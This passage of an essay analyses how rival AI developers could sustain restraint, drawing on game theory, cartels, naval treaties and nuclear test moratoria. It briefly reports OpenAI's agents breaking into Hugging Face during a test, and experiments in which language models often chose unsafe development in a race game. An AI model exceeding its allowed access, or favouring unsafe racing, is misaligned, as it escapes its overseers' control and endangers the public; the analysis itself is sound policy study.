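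In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares the suspicion but wants more regulation. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He asks whether the company should have a say in how fast everyone else may go, and whether the industry should police itself at all.

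One reply is that Amodei made the same kind of argument when OpenAI was clearly ahead, as saanyaojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. This counts against the idea that he invented the argument to defend a lead, although a company that is behind can also gain from slowing the leader.

A second reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that the main duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups argue that compliance would still burden them. A small company that hopes to grow may also worry about crossing the threshold.

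The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Tests, audits and evaluators cost money, which a rich company can spare more easily than a poor one, so they can discourage new competitors. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly affects the leaders, and a follower behind the frontier could carry on and close the gap. But when two companies are level, equal waiting periods preserve both companies' positions, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage.

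A restraint can make the public safer even when the developer profits from it. The profit makes the restraint weaker evidence that the developer is committed, but it also gives an indifferent developer a reason to keep the norm. Legislators can judge a proposal by how much risk it removes and whom it excludes, without first deciding why its supporters want it.

### How far to change one's mind

The table gives rough judgments about each act, not measurements. The last column shows what an observer should believe after seeing that act alone, if they started out thinking the developer was equally likely to be committed or indifferent.

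| Act | Cost and reversibility | Can outsiders check it? | Times likelier from a committed developer | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of support for pacing | almost free, easy to abandon | only the words | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's September training pause | 11 days lost, ended by its own decision | the repairs only in part | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | lost sales, though a later model can recover some | not the internal tests | 1.3 | 0.57 |
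| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | time lost in a close race | not yet | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | little at present, easy to drop | only from inside | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | some staff time and secrecy, short terms | partly, through public reports | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| METR's access at Anthropic | a risk of unwelcome findings, though Anthropic could end it | yes, if METR keeps publishing freely | 2.0 | 0.67 |

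If an observer starts at 0.50, only METR's access at Anthropic raises their belief to the assurance game's two-thirds threshold, and it doesn't raise it any further. No single one of these acts is therefore enough reason for that observer to hold back. Multiplying the ratios would exaggerate the evidence, because several acts by one company may share a motive.

The figures also depend on how much opportunity each company had to show its sincerity. OpenAI acted after a public scandal, when both kinds of developer had strong reasons to be careful, so even complete sincerity would have been hard to detect. thezvi similarly writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

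Better evidence may come early in 2027. Anthropic will have to decide whether to begin pretraining in January, perhaps after a rival has taken the lead. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If Anthropic extended its delay while it was behind, or OpenAI let Transluce publish a case in which OpenAI had ignored a failed test, it would be much harder to imagine an indifferent developer doing the same.

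## How arrangements break down and how they are repaired

A developer that is sure of its rival's good intentions may still have reason to race, because the rival may become strong enough next year to ignore a promise it makes sincerely today. Arrangements also fail when developers copy each other's breaches, punish breaches that never happened, or face a newcomer that never agreed to hold back.

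### When one side expects to become much stronger

A commitment problem arises when both sides would gain from a bargain, but at least one will later have reason to break it and can't prove that it won't. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this idea to explain why a declining state might attack a rising one even if each understood the other's aims perfectly. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders feared growing Russian power for this reason. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

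Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down if power shifts so fast that the change in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 per period and have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of that and give the winner the rest. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning now and will have an 80 percent chance next period. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 percent of 8, or 4.8. If it waits, its rival can threaten war next period and secure 6.4, which is worth 5.76 today. That leaves at most 4.24 for the declining state, so it fights. But if the same shift took four periods, peace could give the declining state as much as 5.8, more than the 4.8 it expects from fighting now.

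A developer can race before its rival does. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same discount factor, joint restraint is worth 30 to each developer, and a breach followed by permanent racing is worth 14. A decisive lead would give the violator 5 in every round and prevent retaliation. If a breach had at least a 44 percent chance of producing such a lead, it would be worthwhile. If dominance were worth 10 a round, a 20 percent chance would be enough. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has reason to race first.

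Repetition doesn't solve this problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to an open gunfight. Neither can rely on punishing treachery in the next round, because the victim won't be there. The fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead can also make people accept dangers they would normally refuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind.

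In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Good conduct today is weak evidence of later restraint, because other countries can still resist. A penalty that looks large now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. American aims could also change as new officials took over, or as dominance became achievable.

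But Patell and Guest stress that AI may never give any country such an advantage. If foreign governments doubt that it will, or expect to catch up later, they may need less reassurance to refrain from extreme measures.

The problem is milder between two American companies. A dominant developer would still answer to courts and legislators, and no recent lead has lasted long. However, a developer that believes AI will soon improve itself very quickly may expect the next lead to last, and that belief is enough to undermine restraint even if it is wrong.

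Fearon points out that a rising state can make itself less threatening by giving up some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A leading developer could similarly give competitors a share of its profits or access to its best model. A follower can also promise to help the leader. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first and would start helping it, though OpenAI kept the right to judge which projects qualified.

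The two sides can also bargain over the speed of the shift in power, which is one reason to pace development. In Powell's model, small changes leave both sides time to adjust the terms. A complete pause may not give them that time, because computing power can keep growing while capabilities stand still, as in Gan's agreement clock.

### Falling behind and imitation

Most breaches won't decide the contest, but they may lead to more breaches. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by pairing people online as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

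The company in front at the end won a prize of 100, or shared it if there was a tie. But a winner that had developed unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had developed unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

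Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to develop unsafely if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and would raise a 50 percent chance of unsafe development to about 65 percent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, players were less likely to develop unsafely the further ahead they were. This association was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Players who had just developed unsafely against a safe opponent were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again the further ahead they were.

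These later findings are exploratory and don't prove that one player's move caused the other's. Each move also reflected everything that had happened earlier in the race.

The prize gave players an unusually strong reason to cheat a little. If an opponent was safe in all nine rounds of a race, a player could win the whole prize by being unsafe in just one. Doing so carried less than a 7 percent chance of a setback when the maximum chance was 60 percent. Few markets reward such a small lead so generously. A setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

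Still, the pattern of imitation fits Panke and Petersohn's account of how unpunished violations spread. Many players also kept choosing the safe option after their opponent had not, which suggests that one breach doesn't necessarily destroy a norm.

### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played the same race. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, people 56 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it did little to predict GPT-5-nano's next move.

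Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

A more basic doubt is whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22.2 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the larger models, which may have understood the game better.

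Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-loving also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. These results are therefore poor evidence of how human executives will behave. They would matter more if developers began to let language models advise them on when to release a product.

### Punishment without a breach

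Under a grim trigger, a false accusation does as much damage as a true one. Suppose that monitors wrongly accuse each developer in 5 percent of quarters and that these errors are independent.

| Developers watched | Average time to the first false accusation | Chance of a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 quarters | 81% |
| 2 | 10.3 quarters | 66% |
| 3 | 7.0 quarters | 54% |
| 6 | 3.8 quarters | 29% |

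With six developers, false alarms end restraint in less than a year on average, even when nobody has broken a norm. To make restraint last 20 quarters, monitors would have to cut their error rate for each developer to about 0.85 percent. False alarms are easy to imagine in AI, because a model that is better than expected may be the result of secret racing or just of a good idea.

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied the same problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. When the price falls, a member can't tell whether a partner has secretly sold more or demand has fallen. In their model, a sufficiently low price starts a price war, a period of open competition after which the members return to the agreement. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so every price war punishes firms that kept to the agreement. The members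 still have to carry out the punishment, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

The same remedy can work in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a false alarm occurs in 10 percent of rounds, a real breach sets off an alarm 80 percent of the time, and the discount factor is 0.9. One round of joint racing after each alarm is too little to deter a breach, but two rounds are enough. With two rounds, the arrangement is worth 27.1 to each developer, compared with 20.5 if each alarm led to permanent racing.

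Both developers must know about the alarm and agree on how long the punishment lasts. If only one of them sees the alarm, the other will mistake the punishment for an unprovoked breach.

People may also find it hard to return to cooperation after it breaks down. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory study that tested Green and Porter's theory, found that permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. In the 1880s, however, a cartel of American railways between Chicago and the East Coast recovered from several price wars.

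An AI race is much harder to reverse than a price war. Railways can raise their fares again, but developers that have raced for two rounds still have the more dangerous models they built. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a short race can push firms' capabilities so far ahead of safety that they would rather keep racing than wait. A race meant as a temporary punishment could therefore become permanent, so a fine or the loss of some shared benefit would be safer.

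### Newcomers

The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed research on cartels in 2006 and found that the average cartel lasted about five years. Many collapsed within a year, while others survived for decades. Cheating ended some, but new competitors and the need to adjust terms as conditions changed were bigger problems. A cartel's high prices attract outside firms, which can undercut its members.

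Pacing creates a similar opening. If the leaders slow to half speed while a newcomer six months behind continues at full speed, the newcomer will catch up in a year. If the leaders stop completely, it will catch up in six months. Before the newcomer catches up, the leaders have to bring it into the arrangement, persuade a government to restrain it, or decide how much of their lead they are willing to lose.

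A newcomer that preferred to stay outside the arrangement while it was behind may become willing to join once it has a large business to protect. The leaders could make joining more attractive by letting it help write the tests. If they offer only rules they wrote for themselves, it may suspect that the arrangement exists to keep it behind.

Building a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, so newcomers can't appear as quickly as in many ordinary markets. But staff can leave and take their knowledge with them, and newcomers can build on published weights.

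Cartels differ from safety norms in other ways. They usually have to hide from the law, and many end because the authorities discover them. Developers can follow safety norms openly, and a legislature can extend those norms to companies that never agreed to them. A new competitor usually benefits a cartel's customers, but a new AI developer that releases an untested model may endanger everyone.

### Japan leaves the naval treaties

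A member can also leave openly. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese naval officers found this humiliating. After Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted further limits in 1930, a nationalist shot him, and he died the following year.

Japan later demanded equal limits, which the other powers refused. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice to leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a conference on a new agreement. Once the limits expired, it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Its designers had begun planning it in 1934.

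The case shows that domestic politics can remove the people who want to stay in an arrangement. At an AI company, the board can replace executives who want to stay, investors can demand faster growth, and a government can threaten to take its business elsewhere, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. A company may therefore leave an arrangement while many of its managers still believe in it.

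The naval treaties openly fixed each country's rank, so they resemble an equal limit on the speed of AI development more than a duty to test models. Japan also wanted control over territory in Asia, so a better ratio of battleships might not have satisfied it, whereas an ambitious AI developer may want only customers.

### Thirty-four months without nuclear tests

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 ended much more suddenly. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain completed their own tests before stopping at the end of October. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, all three countries refrained from testing while they negotiated a treaty, bound only by their own statements.

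In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test nuclear weapons again, though he promised to announce any resumption first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume testing unless the West did. France, which had never agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

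On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and blamed Western policy, including the French tests. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than 50 tests by early November. The United States responded with an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet test, but didn't begin a new series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

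The French tests gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume testing, but it must have prepared such a large series well before the announcement. A developer could likewise keep to a pause in training while collecting chips and data to use when it ended. Rivals would then need time to respond, as the United States did. They could shorten that delay by keeping some capacity in reserve, although this might look like preparation for a breach.

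The three governments later repaired part of the arrangement. In 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty was narrower than the moratorium, but each side could check for banned tests largely with its own instruments. France and China did not join the treaty.

AI developers can't monitor each other nearly as well as governments could monitor nuclear tests, because a training run doesn't produce fallout or shake the ground in other countries. A pause also costs developers revenue, which governments didn't lose when they stopped testing. The repair governments used may still be worth copying. If developers can't agree on how to verify a limit on all research, they could begin by limiting the largest training runs, which are harder to hide.

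### Responding in proportion

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In those that lasted, the first penalty for breaking a rule was often small, and repeat offenders faced larger ones. A small penalty shows the offender that others have noticed, but it doesn't drive away someone who made a mistake.

If a developer seems to have broken a norm, the first step could be a public request for an explanation. An independent investigation might follow, and then the loss of access to a shared programme of tests. Racing would be the last resort. A joint decision to exclude a competitor could raise antitrust questions, so it would be safer for an outside body to decide the penalty under rules the developers had published in advance.

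Waiting for more evidence also reduces wrongful punishments. Suppose the six developers from the earlier example act only after monitors have accused the same company in two consecutive quarters. If the mistakes are independent, the average time to a wrongful punishment rises from under 4 quarters to about 70. But waiting also delays action against real violators. If monitors notice a real breach in 80 percent of quarters, the average time to punishment rises from 1.25 quarters to about 2.8.

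The benefit would be much smaller if the same faulty test caused both accusations, so a different team should do the second check using a different method.

### Forgiveness

Proportionate responses can also prolong a conflict. Under tit for tat, each developer copies its rival's last move. If one punishes the other by mistake, the other punishes it in return, and they may take turns retaliating indefinitely.

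The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund proposed a more generous version in 1992, in which a player sometimes leaves a breach unpunished. In their model, the best rate of forgiveness is one breach in three if the players are very patient and the payoffs are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. A mistaken punishment then leads to only two more punishments on average. If the developers forgave more often than that, a developer would gain by breaking the norm.

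People seem able to learn to forgive bad moves that may be mistakes. In a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes changed their intended moves. When cooperation could benefit them, many successful players waited for a second or third bad move before retaliating, and later cooperated again. This is more encouraging than the laboratory study of price wars, but the stakes in the experiment were small, whereas forgiving even one unsafe AI release could be catastrophic.

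### Telling an accident from a breach

Developers can be more forgiving if they can tell what went wrong. American aviation tries to separate mistakes from misconduct. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about safety problems. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

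A similar rule could encourage developers to report incidents that rivals might never discover. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had lost control of a test, which was a serious failure but not a decision to abandon the shared norms. If other developers had responded by cutting their own tests, they would have made a second accident more likely.

A company could call a deliberate breach an accident, so investigators should ask whether it reported the problem before others found it and whether it kept any advantage. If a developer trained a model for a month beyond an agreed limit because of a faulty counter, it could delay its next run by a month to give up the advantage. An apology would be less convincing if the developer kept its lead. Repeated accidents of the same kind should count as a breach, since a careful company would have fixed the cause.

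The United States and the Soviet Union set up a private commission in 1972 to discuss suspected violations of their arms control agreements. It cleared up several ambiguous cases but could not settle the most serious one, which concerned a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty on missile defences and agreed to dismantle it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute.

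Such a commission works best when both sides want to find an innocent explanation. A commission for AI developers would also need to inspect internal records, because satellite images can't show whether a developer skipped a safety test.

### Making amends and changing the terms

A violator can make amends by holding back while the injured developer moves ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, one round of this gives the violator 0 instead of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 2.7 at the time of the breach, more than the 2 gained by breaching. If the breach went unnoticed for six rounds, the violator would have to hold back for nine rounds to outweigh the gain.

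The injured developer gets 5 in each of those rounds, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment early. Under a grim trigger, which punishes a breach with permanent racing, both sides would soon want to forget the breach and start again. If they know this in advance, the threat is not credible. But letting a rival race is dangerous in AI, so computing power or money would often be better compensation.

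Some cartels have used a similar system. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, members that sold more than their quota had to buy from those that had sold less. In a 2011 study, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with compensation schemes were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. Retaliation may have been partly a symptom of trouble, and their sample contained only cartels that the authorities had caught. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on retaliation alone.

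Developers will also need to change rules that no longer fit. An old test may miss new dangers, or a limit on the pace of development may be stricter than necessary after safety research has advanced. If developers can change the rules only by breaking them, honest disagreement will look like defection. Regular reviews would avoid this. The review dates should be fixed in advance, so that a company can't demand a review just because its latest model has failed.

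### Giving notice before leaving

A developer that announces it is leaving an arrangement loses the advantage of surprise. In the prisoner's dilemma, secretly breaking the arrangement earns 5 in the first round, compared with 3 if both developers keep to it. If the rival has enough warning to race at the same time, the developer that leaves earns only 1.

A notice period also gives others time to change the developer's mind. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Ten years later it left, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

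California requires developers to publish a changed safety framework within 30 days after the change, so rivals get no advance warning. Developers could promise to announce any loosening of their rules 60 or 90 days before it affects a model, with an exception for emergencies that an outside evaluator confirms. The promise should also cover preparations, because Japan and the Soviet Union had both started planning before they gave notice, although Japan gave two years' notice and the Soviet Union only two days'.
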